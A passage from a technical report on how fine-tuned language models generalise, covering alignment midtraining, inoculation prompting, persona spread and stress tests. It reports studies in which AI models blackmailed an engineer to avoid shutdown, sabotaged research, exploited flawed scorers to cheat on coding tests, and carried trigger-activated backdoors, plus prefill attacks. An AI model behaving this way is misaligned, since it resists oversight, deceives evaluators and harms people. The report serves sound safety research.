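The formula describes the best policy under a penalty, but some training runs use a very weak penalty or none. In those runs, a can become extremely large, and even a rare behaviour can become dominant if the model produces it often enough for training to reward it. The experiments also measured skill rather than goals, but the formula applies to anything that earns reward. A proxy that the base model already follows sometimes therefore has an early advantage over an intended target that the model almost never reaches.

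### Abrupt changes between checkpoints

A base model's preferences are less settled than you would expect from its ordinary test scores. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during pretraining. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared many checkpoints of OLMo3, an open model whose developers released its checkpoints and training data.

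In one test, the prompt contains worked sums whose answers happen to be 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model answers 4 if it continues the pattern and 8 if it does the arithmetic. Both rules fit the examples in the prompt. OLMo3-32B got 81% right after training on 2.17 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Scores on common benchmarks were stable over pretraining.

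Similar jumps appeared in tests where a memorised association conflicted with the examples in the prompt, or an intuitive answer conflicted with the correct one. Another test gave the model about 100 ordinary biographical facts about an unnamed historical figure. From about 2 trillion training tokens onwards, OLMo3-32B named one such figure correctly around 90% of the time, but its accuracy on further questions about him, such as who his doctor was, varied between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next. If fine-tuning works by activating characters, the same data may affect checkpoints differently when their knowledge of a character varies.

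When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned many checkpoints on the same insecure code, some became more misaligned and others became slightly safer. Emergent misalignment results from a single checkpoint may therefore not hold for the whole model family.

The cause of these jumps is unclear. The researchers ruled out random variation between individual training steps, since one more step hardly changed the results. Averaging the parameters of five checkpoints reduced the jumps but did not remove them. The researchers suspect that general and shallow solutions compete for the network's limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training determine which one dominates. Larger models relied on shallow patterns less often, but their results jumped in the same way on harder tasks.

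These differences can persist through later training. The team used its low-compute tests to pick one checkpoint that generalised well, at 4.5 trillion tokens, and one that generalised badly, at 4.9 trillion. After the same fine-tuning on mathematics, the first scored 36.3% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and the second scored 29.8%. After general fine-tuning with a small amount of safety data, the first scored 53% and the second 21% on resistance to prefilled answers, an attack in which someone writes the opening words of a harmful reply and lets the model continue.

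The researchers chose the second checkpoint because it was weak, so these gaps are larger than what a trainer would gain over a typical choice. The 4.5-trillion checkpoint also beat the final version of the base model, which most people would use. But a checkpoint that did well on one dataset often did badly on another of the same kind, so a trainer would need several tests to choose one. Only trainers who have the intermediate checkpoints can make this choice.

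### Training added before fine-tuning

Developers can also change the preferences themselves by adding documents to the model's training before fine-tuning. If they do this between pretraining and fine-tuning, the extra stage is usually called midtraining. The documents look like ordinary web pages, articles or stories, and describe how an AI system behaves and why.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One used ordinary web text, and one used text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two used ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned option in two-option questions about such situations.

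| Pretraining data | Questions on situations in the invented documents | Questions on other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding documents about well-behaved AI worked better than removing discussion of AI. Much of the difference remained after fine-tuning. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training, or in a short extra stage after it, gave most of the benefit.

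Some of the results are harder to explain. After fine-tuning, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI did better than the ordinary one, although it had started out worse. The documents about good behaviour also did not protect a model against emergent misalignment. The questions were simple, each with two options and no actions to carry out, and pretraining cost too much for the team to train more than one copy of each model.

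Anthropic has used a related method on its Claude models. In one of its tests, a model working as an agent with access to a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Earlier Claude models often blackmailed the engineer. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to Claude's safety training, which then consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. In a situation with tools, the model therefore fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AI systems, including those in science fiction.

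Two findings support this explanation. In a test about sabotaging research, the model misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, which presumably weakened the link to its safety training. Training on fictional stories about admirable AI systems also reduced misbehaviour, although none of the stories involved blackmail or resembled the tests. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% with a larger collection that also included documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character it wants Claude to have. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

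The content of the demonstrations mattered as well. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in situations very like the tests reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also discussed the values behind the decision, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set, in which the assistant advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma, worked equally well. It probably generalises better, since that set resembles the tests far less. These results come from a developer testing its own models. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect such methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

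When several targets fit the fine-tuning data equally well, the documents a model was trained on earlier can also determine which one it learns. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models, each on documents about a different specification of good behaviour, and then gave them identical fine-tuning. The models generalised to different values.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined how robust this effect is. In its invented world, an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents describes clerks who follow a charter, which shares out work by fixed rules and ignores price. Another describes clerks who choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained models on one set or the other, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 assignments where both principles led to the same choice (α = 0). On new assignments where the principles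 led to different choices, a large model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and one trained on the profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

The effect was easy to undo. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases that favoured the cheapest crew, the charter model's rate fell from 90% to 13%. In this report's terms, those 164 examples are distinguishing cases. This sensitivity is useful when correct examples override an unwanted preference, but it also means that the same number of labelling mistakes could cancel the effect of 190 million tokens of careful preparation. In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as much as before, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change.

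The documents were also a weak substitute for demonstrations. The charter has seven rules, and in one experiment the fine-tuning data demonstrated only five of them. The largest model followed the other two 53% of the time if its earlier training included documents about the charter, and 19% if it did not. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the documents described these two rules without examples of anyone applying them. In a second setting, which used an invented programming language, models followed the undemonstrated rules less and less often as fine-tuning continued.

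Reinforcement learning weakened the effect further. With supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, reading about the charter raised the share of charter choices by 34 percentage points in one model. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, reading about the charter raised the share by only 8 points, and models mostly chose the cheapest crew whatever they had read. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

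This seems to contradict Anthropic's finding that the benefits persist through reinforcement learning, but Anthropic's later training rewarded harmless behaviour, which agreed with the documents. In the trading task, the reward fitted both principles, so it did not counter whatever else inclined the models towards low prices. Baines and colleagues also ran most of their settings only once, and developers may have better methods than the published ones. For now, a developer who cares about a particular rule should demonstrate it during fine-tuning wherever possible and use documents for situations that nobody can demonstrate, where following the rule 53% of the time is still much better than 19%.

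## Choosing the prompts under which a language model is fine-tuned

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a feature that let users choose the chatbot's personality. One option, Nerdy, used a system prompt (an instruction that precedes the whole conversation) telling the model to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

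The reward for the Nerdy style was largely responsible for the increase in creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined, this reward tended to be higher for answers with creature words than for answers to the same problem without them. OpenAI gave the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but creature words increased during training by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. Some of the models' outputs also went into later fine-tuning data, which could spread the habit further. The case doesn't show how much each route contributed, but the behaviour clearly spread beyond the prompt under which it was rewarded.

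The training context is the fixed text that precedes every example during fine-tuning. A trainer can choose its wording to influence what a model learns from the examples and which prompts later elicit the learned behaviour.

### Asking for the unwanted trait

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, proposed a way to teach a model only one of two traits that appear in the same examples:

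1. Keep the questions and answers in the fine-tuning data as they are.
2. Before each example, add a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait.
3. Fine-tune the model as usual.
4. Leave the added prompt out when the model is in use.

In one test, GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on short mathematics questions whose answers were correct but always in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered even unrelated questions in Spanish and capitals. Every training example had both traits, so nothing in the data trained the model to use one without the other.

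Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capitals. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered unrelated questions in English but still often used capitals. When the examples began with "You always capitalize your responses", it answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals. The trainer could therefore choose which trait the model kept by changing only the prompt. The Spanish prompt also somewhat reduced GPT-4.1's use of capitals. Tan and colleagues could not explain this, and it did not happen when they repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B.

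The method also works when the traits appear in separate examples. In another experiment, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When the researchers added the Spanish prompt only to the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French.

### Results on emergent misalignment

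Tan and colleagues then tried the method on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One contained insecure code, another contained answers that exploited flaws in how a task was scored, and the third contained answers expressing odd tastes in art, music and literature. When asked what music it liked, for example, the assistant named out-of-tune recorder solos. Models trained on these harmless answers about taste still gave some misaligned answers to other questions, whereas models trained on popular tastes did not.

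Fine-tuning under a single prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced misalignment in all three cases. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset and showed it without the prompt. They also did about as well as the other fine-tuned models on tests of general ability.

The odd-tastes result is the hardest to explain, because the data contains no evil behaviour for the model to copy. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model still treats the answers as a sign of bad intent, and that the prompt explains this intent, so the model's usual character doesn't have to change. This would also explain why training on insecure code did little harm when the users in the examples said they needed the code for a security class.

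The method can even work against a trait that appears only after a hidden trigger. The researchers mixed 6,000 secure code examples with 6,000 insecure ones, and put a special sequence of characters in the user's request in each insecure example. The resulting model was misaligned mainly when the sequence was present. A training prompt that described an assistant as malicious only when "an unusual token" appears prevented most of this misalignment, so the trainer did not need to know the sequence or which examples contained it. The plain "malicious, evil assistant" prompt was much less effective here.

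*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* later tested the method on three models of 6.9 billion parameters, two of which had undergone the kind of alignment pretraining that Tice and colleagues studied. A strong inoculation prompt lowered emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in all three. Pretraining on documents about well-behaved AI had not protected models from emergent misalignment, so a trainer may want to combine it with inoculation prompting.

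### Why an expected trait changes the model less

The proposed explanation is that the prompt makes the trait less surprising to the model. Fine-tuning changes a model most when the model gives the training answers a low probability. If a prompt already makes the model likely to answer in Spanish, training on Spanish examples changes it little.

We can estimate the size of this effect by treating the choice of Spanish as a single yes-or-no decision. If the model chooses Spanish with probability p, and a fraction d of the training answers are in Spanish, gradient descent on the usual cross-entropy loss changes the score for Spanish in proportion to d − p. In the first experiment, all the training answers are in Spanish, so d is 1. If the prompt raises p from 0.01 to 0.95, the push towards Spanish falls from 0.99 to 0.05, about a twentieth as much. The prompt doesn't make capitals any more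 likely, so the push towards capitals stays at about 0.99.

If d is below 1, the push can change direction. With d = 0.5 and p = 0.95, it is −0.45, so training makes the trait less likely under that prompt. In a comment under the forum post *Inoculation prompting*, someone who worked on a parallel project gives a similar explanation. They say the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training does not strengthen the bad character. Their project began with the theory that the prompt turns cheating into obedience and so preserves the model's habit of following instructions, but the commenter no longer thinks the method works that way.

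Tan and colleagues tested their explanation by varying the prompt. On the insecure code, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the assistant's code worked about as well as the one about malice. A placebo with almost the same wording, which only mentioned that users often ask for code, did not work, and neither did a meaningless string of characters. The prompt's meaning therefore matters, and even small differences in meaning can change the result, since prompts that mentioned malice worked better than prompts that only mentioned being evil.

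They also tracked Qwen2.5-7B during training. When it was trained with the Spanish prompt, answers in English capitals quickly became very likely under a neutral prompt, while the probability of ordinary Spanish answers soon levelled off. The explanation predicts this, because the model had much to learn about capitals and little about Spanish.

In the most direct test, the researchers taught a model to answer in capitals when the prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then trained it on answers in capitalised Spanish. "You are Bob" worked about as well as an inoculation prompt as an explicit request for Spanish did, although it had no such effect before the first stage. "You are Alice" worked less well, so a prompt that the model has learned to associate with a behaviour does not always make a good inoculation prompt.

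A prompt may not be necessary. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes a method that supplies the unwanted trait through an adapter, a small set of extra parameters. The trainer attaches an adapter that already produces the trait, keeps it fixed during fine-tuning, and removes it afterwards. The basic version strongly suppressed the unwanted trait, which fits the idea that supplying a trait from outside reduces the pressure to learn it. But it kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did.

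### How much comes from changing the prompt

Inoculation adds a request for the trait to the training prompt, which also makes that prompt different from the one used at deployment. This difference may reduce the trait by itself, because a model can learn to behave in a certain way only when a particular text is present.

*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, by Riché and Warncke, reports tests of inoculation prompting in seven experimental setups. In several of them, training with a fixed but irrelevant prompt, such as a fact about Venus, also reduced a trait when the model was tested without that prompt. Emergent misalignment fell even when the model was trained under one bland system prompt and tested under another. Riché and Warncke then replaced the single inoculation prompt with thousands of rephrasings, so that no exact wording could serve as a cue. The wanted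 trait often recovered, but in most setups the unwanted trait increased too.

They still think that genuine inoculation accounts for most of the effect where the method works well, but they could not determine its share. The evidence on irrelevant prompts is also mixed. In their version of the Spanish-and-capitals experiment, such prompts did not suppress either trait on unrelated questions and even strengthened them. Tan and colleagues' placebo did not work on insecure code, and *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that prompts asking for the trait reduced misalignment more than placebos did. Merely changing the wording therefore seems to have a real effect, but one that varies a lot between setups.

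Riché and Warncke also warn about prompts that ask for exactly what the examples teach. If a dataset contains bad medical advice and the prompt asks for bad medical advice, the model may already give such answers and have almost nothing left to learn. Misalignment then stays low because training hardly changed the model. A trainer can detect this by checking whether the model learned the wanted trait.

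Suppressing a trait through inoculation may not be enough, because it can make a bad answer less likely without teaching the model a good one. A sycophantic model agrees with users' false claims, and a better one has to reject the claim and give the right answer. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that inoculation rarely produced such corrections in tests on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers.

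### Suppressed traits that return

A model that has learned to show a trait only under certain prompts can show it again when someone uses such a prompt. Tan and colleagues saw this with the insecure-code models, where a one-line system prompt could still bring out broad misalignment. Their paper gives the line once as "You write insecure code" and once as "You write secure code". *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found the same problem with two other common remedies, mixing harmful examples with harmless ones and fine-tuning on good behaviour afterwards. Ordinary tests showed little misalignment after any of the three remedies, but certain cues in the prompt brought it back.

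These cues are hard to guess. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes a finding that statements structured like an inoculation prompt can trigger misalignment even if they mean the opposite. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked for a better way to predict the triggers than by their wording. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on five sets of bad advice, always under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and then tested them under a wide range of system prompts.

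The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty prompt and 48.1% of the time with the original malicious prompt. A malicious prompt may draw some harmful answers from any model, so the milder prompts are more informative. Some milder prompts, such as those about unusual tips, also raised the rate.

For each prompt, Kwon and colleagues recorded the model's hidden state (a list of numbers the network computes) at the last token before it starts to answer. They compared it with the average hidden state on the inoculated training examples. The closer the two were, the more misaligned the answers tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.89 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The correlations were lower, at 0.67 and 0.51, for a standard measure of similarity between the prompts' texts.

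The difference was much larger in a repeat of the test with capital letters as the suppressed trait. Hidden-state similarity gave correlations of 0.90 and 0.92, while text similarity gave −0.24 and −0.19. A formal announcement may lead the model into a state similar to the one produced by "You always capitalize your responses", even if the two texts are not alike.

These figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the network layer with the highest correlation. They also point out that correlations do not establish that similar states cause the trait to return. Even so, a trainer could use the measure to rank hundreds of candidate prompts and test the closest ones first.

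### Inoculation through midtraining

Ordinary words in an inoculation prompt already have meanings, which may overlap with what users write later. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to avoid this overlap by using a new token to name a quarantine mode. To teach the model what the new token meant, they first trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of documents. These described AI systems that behave unsafely in quarantine mode, for research purposes, and normally outside it.

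They then fine-tuned the model on 18,447 conversations containing risky medical, financial and sports advice, under system prompts that placed it in quarantine mode. In tests without the new token, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time and misaligned answers on six broader tests 17% of the time. A comparison model with the same fine-tuning prompts but none of the documents did so 49% and 41% of the time, so the prompt alone cannot account for the improvement. When some of the training answers were also in German or Shakespearean English, the model still picked up the style.

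But part of the benefit had little to do with safety. In other versions of the documents, quarantine mode made the AI relate everything to baking or to the Golden Gate Bridge, or did not change its behaviour. On average, these versions still lowered the two rates by about 9 and 13 percentage points. The documents may have taught the model that behaviour can depend on a mode, whatever the mode is for.

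The new token did not confine the behaviour to prompts that contained it either. When the test prompt placed the model in "quarantine mode", using the ordinary English word instead of the new token, the rates of misalignment rose from 21% and 17% to 51% and 37%. The rates were 43% and 33% with "simulation mode", and 38% and 27% with "sandbox mode". Before fine-tuning on risky advice, all these prompts had produced almost no misalignment.

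O'Brien and colleagues also used reinforcement learning with two rewards, one for giving dangerous advice and one for following formatting instructions. A question about skydiving, for example, might come with instructions to avoid exclamation marks and end every sentence with a certain word. The model learned to follow such instructions with or without the new token. But its misaligned answers came to depend partly on the instructions, and adding formatting instructions to a test question made such answers more likely.

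The format instructions had accompanied the reward for dangerous advice throughout training, so the model could have learned to treat them as a cue for giving it. With ordinary inoculation prompting, they made hardly any difference. The researchers suggest that an explicit request for dangerous advice already accounts for the danger, which leaves the format little to explain. The new token, whose meaning came from earlier documents, seems to have competed less strongly with the format as an explanation.

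In most comparisons, inoculation prompting did as well as the midtraining method or better, with much less work. One exception was reinforcement learning on dangerous advice alone, where the midtrained model with the widest range of documents stayed safe in every run and inoculation prompting failed in at least one. The midtraining method did not work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model and had mixed results at 550 billion. Training on 1.8 billion tokens of documents worked less well than training on 300 million. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on invented documents did not protect against emergent misalignment from reward hacking.

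### The persona hierarchy model

These experiments all raise the problem of predicting how far a behaviour will spread beyond its training prompt. OpenAI's creature words spread to other prompts, but many inoculated traits mostly did not. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* that the spread depends on how close the training prompt is to the model's default persona, the character it adopts when it has no special instructions.

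According to this account, other prompts create local personas, but the default persona influences all of them. Fine-tuning under a prompt close to the default changes the default persona, so the new behaviour appears under every prompt. If the prompt is distant from the default, fine-tuning mainly changes a local persona, and the behaviour stays with that persona.

To illustrate the influence of the default, the researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, without a system prompt to accept harmful requests. Its acceptance rate rose from 0% to 100%. Adding a system prompt with instructions to refuse such requests lowered the rate only to 26.2%, whereas the original model accepted none with the same prompt.

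For the main test, they trained 120 models, one for each combination of two base models, four behaviours and 15 training prompts. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning more briefly, agreeing with users' wrong solutions, and cheating on coding tests. They defined the narrowness of each result as

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts,

leaving out prompts that explicitly asked for the behaviour. For example, a Llama-3.1-8B model trained to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant" did so 60.1% of the time under that prompt and 50.5% of the time under others. Its narrowness was 9.6 percentage points, so the behaviour had spread widely.

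Before any fine-tuning, the researchers also measured how far each prompt was from the default persona. They placed the prompt before each of 10,000 texts from the web and averaged the hidden states at the last input token. The distance was 1 minus the cosine of the angle between this average and the one for the default prompt, so it was 0 when the two averages pointed in the same direction.

The further a training prompt was from the default, the more the behaviour stayed confined to the training prompt. Distance and confinement had a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. (The paper's abstract refers to similarity, but the measurements are of distance.) Squaring the correlations suggests that distance accounts for roughly half the variation in confinement in the first model and a third in the second. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend using distance to rank prompts,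 not to predict an exact rate of spread.

The network's internal activity gives some support to the idea of a shared part. The researchers took trained models and restored the original hidden states at chosen positions in the input. When the behaviour had stayed narrow, restoring them at the system prompt removed more of it than restoring them at the marker that opens the assistant's reply, which is the same under every prompt. When the behaviour had spread, restoring them at the marker removed more.

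The model may also explain why inoculation can suppress wanted traits. "You are a malicious, evil assistant" is probably far from the default persona, so training under it should tend to confine everything the language model learns to that prompt. The request for malice adds a selective effect. This would fit the successes that Tan and colleagues reported and the side effects that Riché and Warncke found, but Zhao and colleagues did not measure the two effects separately.

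### Earlier fine-tuning can widen later spread

Developers usually fine-tune a model in several stages, and the order matters. Zhao and colleagues first trained models on one behaviour under the default prompt, then on another behaviour under a different prompt. The first stage made the second behaviour spread more widely. For example, when the first stage trained on goblins, the narrowness of the second behaviour, agreeing with wrong solutions, fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points. The first stage also moved the hidden states for the second stage's prompts closer to those for the default prompt.

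To move a prompt towards the default, the researchers then trained a model to respond to 8,000 web texts under a playful-mentor prompt as it would have under the default prompt. When they later trained it to cheat under the playful prompt, narrowness was −0.1 points instead of 18.5, meaning the cheating was about as common under other prompts as under the training prompt. Narrowness fell in all nine combinations of prompt and behaviour that they tried.

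However, some of the changes must have causes other than distance, including chance. In one control, the first stage involved two unrelated prompts and barely changed the playful prompt's distance from the default. The narrowness of agreeing with wrong solutions still fell from 26.0 to 16.9 points, while that of cheating rose from 18.5 to 26.0.

These results may help explain why the creature words spread. When Zhao and colleagues trained a fresh model to mention goblins under the playful-mentor prompt, the behaviour stayed mostly confined to that prompt, with a narrowness of 61.9 points. OpenAI's models, however, go through many stages of training, and stages under ordinary prompts may have brought the Nerdy personality closer to the default. Nobody has tested this on OpenAI's models, and the reuse of their outputs could also explain the spread. Either way, a trainer who relies on a special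 prompt to contain a behaviour should repeat the tests after each new stage.

### Protecting the default persona during training

If a behaviour spreads by changing the default persona, keeping that persona fixed should confine the behaviour. Zhao and colleagues add a penalty to the loss:

total loss = task loss under the training prompt + D(f₀, f) under the default prompt,

where f₀ is the original model, f is the model in training, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The model can change freely under the training prompt but has to answer as before under the default one. They call this persona-preserving regularisation.

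The penalty worked well in supervised fine-tuning, even with a training prompt as ordinary as "You are a helpful assistant". With the penalty, the Llama model mentioned goblins 64.0% of the time under that prompt and 6.1% of the time under others, compared with 50.5% under others without it. Adding the original model's answers under the default prompt to the training data worked about as well and is simpler to set up.

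Another version used reinforcement learning, with Qwen3-4B and a set of programming problems. The scoring program was flawed and gave full reward to any answer that included its own test function, provided the function ran without an error. Once the model learned to exploit this, it could get full reward for a wrong solution by including an empty test. The table gives the range of results over four test prompts, one of which forbade cheating.

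| Training method | Answers that cheated | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 0% | 37–43% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 42–55% | 43–45% |
| With the usual penalty for departing from the original model | 0% | 39–42% |
| With inoculation prompting | 23–45% | 38–40% |
| With persona-preserving regularisation | at most 0.2% | 43–45% |

Both the usual penalty and the new one stopped the cheating, but the usual one also prevented most of the improvement in skill, while the new one preserved the improvement.

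Cheating almost disappeared even under the training prompt, where the penalty did not apply, so the penalty did more than confine cheating to that prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it made the model less likely to try the trick, so reinforcement learning had no cheating to reward. This agrees with the policy-selection equations, in which a behaviour with a tiny weight hardly grows. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples show the behaviour directly, so the model learns it under the training prompt anyway.

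The result needs confirmation on larger models and on tasks with more than one way to cheat. The penalty also preserves the default persona, including any faults. If the original model already cheats under its default prompt, the penalty does not train it to stop.

The poor result for inoculation prompting in the table is not unusual. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Anthropic has reported using the method on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but it only partly prevents reward hacking in reinforcement learning. The prompt's wording may matter. *Alex Mallen's Shortform* notes that general prompts worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, while supervised fine-tuning needed prompts that described the particular misbehaviour. One possible reason is that in reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers after reading the prompt, so any cheating it does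 is already likely under that prompt. In supervised fine-tuning the answers come from elsewhere and may be unlikely under a general prompt.

### Whether to spread, confine or remove a behaviour

A trainer who wants a model to show a good behaviour everywhere should train it on that behaviour under many prompts, including the default one and others close to those in use. This is domain randomisation applied to the prompt, and it keeps the model from using any particular wording as a cue. If training uses a single fixed prompt, even a bland one, the good behaviour may come to depend on that prompt.

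If most examples combine a wanted and an unwanted behaviour, the trainer can treat the few clean ones differently. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues tested this in *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), using data in which only 5% of examples were clean. In one of their six tasks, they trained a model to use technical terms on examples that also contained harmful financial advice. They put an inoculation prompt before the mixed examples and various other prompts before the clean ones, some neutral, some irrelevant, and some asking the model not to show the unwanted behaviour. They also repeated the clean examples until they made up 25% of the training run, so the model saw each one about five times as often.

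The clean examples are distinguishing cases because a model that shows both behaviours does badly on them. This method reduced the unwanted behaviour more than ordinary inoculation did in all six tasks, and on average it kept more of the wanted behaviour. It also produced less emergent misalignment in the three tasks with harmful advice. Part of the gain came from the repetition, but the method still did better than ordinary inoculation with the same repetition. The model still showed the unwanted behaviour when asked for it, though less so if the trainer also paired some clean answers with the inoculation prompt.

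Mistakenly treating a mixed example as clean increased the unwanted behaviour a good deal, because the model was then trained on that behaviour under ordinary prompts, while treating a clean example as mixed did little harm. A trainer should therefore count an example as clean only when there is strong evidence for it, even if this leaves few clean examples. Repeating the clean examples helped even when they made up just 1% of the data.

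Removing the flawed examples is still the better choice when enough clean ones are available. On ordinary prompts, models trained entirely on clean data showed less of the unwanted behaviour than models trained with Dymkiewicz and colleagues' method, but the clean-data models had 20 times as many clean examples. Training on the clean 5% alone preserved much less of the wanted behaviour, and repeating those examples for the length of a full training run made many answers incoherent or unusable in some tasks.

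Developers also have to find the flaw in time to remove it. In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered those words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins even more often than the previous model, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool's prompt to discourage the mentions.

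## Testing which target was learned

To find out which of the remaining candidate targets a system has learned, a trainer has to observe the system in situations where those targets would lead to different behaviour. It helps to write down beforehand what the system should do in those situations. D'Amour and colleagues call such a statement a contract, and they use stress tests to try to prove it false. For CoinRun, the contract might be that the agent goes to the coin wherever it is.

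### Changing one feature at a time

The same researchers describe three kinds of stress test. A stratified test compares scores on different parts of an ordinary test set, such as patients with different skin types. A shifted test measures the average score on a new distribution, such as photographs from an unfamiliar camera. A contrastive test alters a single example and checks whether the output changes as it should. Average scores can reveal that something is wrong, but contrastive tests are better at identifying the feature responsible. In CoinRun, the trainer could do a contrastive test by running the agent twice on the same level, moving only the coin between runs. If the trainer also changed the background, either change could explain a failure.

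Tests of language can follow the same plan. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. One shortcut is to answer yes whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second. This gives the wrong answer for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". The test set, HANS, contains pairs like this one. It also contains pairs for which the shortcut is right, because otherwise a model that always answered no would get full marks.

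Changing one feature at a time takes few tests, but it can miss rules that depend on combinations. Two extra pictures were enough for the circles and squares, but if five features had always varied together, training would have left out 30 kinds of picture. Changing one feature at a time from each of the two training kinds covers only ten of them. A system could pass those ten tests and go wrong on the other 20, so a trainer should also test the combinations that are most likely to come up in use. Much broader testing is practical in small simulations. Brown and Young trained agents in more than 100 different ways and tested each agent in more than 250 new environments.

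### Scoring competence and target separately

A system that earns low reward after a shift may have lost its skill or pursued something else. To tell which, the trainer should test cases where pursuing the intended target and pursuing the proxy lead to different behavior, and score each case against both.

| Intended target | Proxy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved | Missed | The system follows the intended target, or another proxy that agrees with it here |
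| Missed | Achieved | The system follows this proxy |
| Missed | Missed | The system has lost its skill, or follows a proxy that nobody listed |
| Achieved | Achieved | This case does not separate the two |

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* used this double scoring to check that its maze agents had kept their skills. The researchers ran each agent in 256 distinguishing levels and calculated its reward under both goals. They added 256 ordinary levels as a further check.

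In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues counted a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck, reaching neither the coin nor the end of the level, and goal misgeneralisation when it reached the end without getting the coin. However, they measured capability failures in levels like those in training and goal misgeneralisation in levels with randomly placed coins. Counting both in the levels with randomly placed coins would show whether moving the coin made the agent more likely to die.

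### How often the system succeeds by accident

An agent running to the end of a CoinRun level sometimes hits the coin on the way. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy would collect the coin if it couldn't see it. The comparison suggested that the coin slightly influenced even the agent whose training levels always had the coin at the end.

Without a baseline, a success rate can be very misleading. If s is the system's success rate and b is the baseline, then

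(s − b)/(1 − b)

is the share of the possible improvement over accidental success that the system achieved. Armstrong and colleagues' standard agent got the coin 59.1% of the time, against 55.5% for always moving right, so its share was only 8%. The share was 36% for their agent that learned from a person's choice between two reward functions.

The best baseline for accidental success is the trained system with the relevant feature hidden, because it has the same skill at everything else. A simple scripted policy may die more often than the trained system, which would make its rate of accidental success too low. Hiding the feature can disturb the system in other ways, so the trainer should check that it still behaves normally.

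In classification, a score well below chance can be more informative than a score near chance. On the HANS pairs where the word-overlap shortcut fails, guessing gives 50% accuracy and the shortcut gives 0%. A model that scores close to 0% is therefore probably following the shortcut, while one that scores 50% may just be guessing.

### Value estimates and a permeable wall

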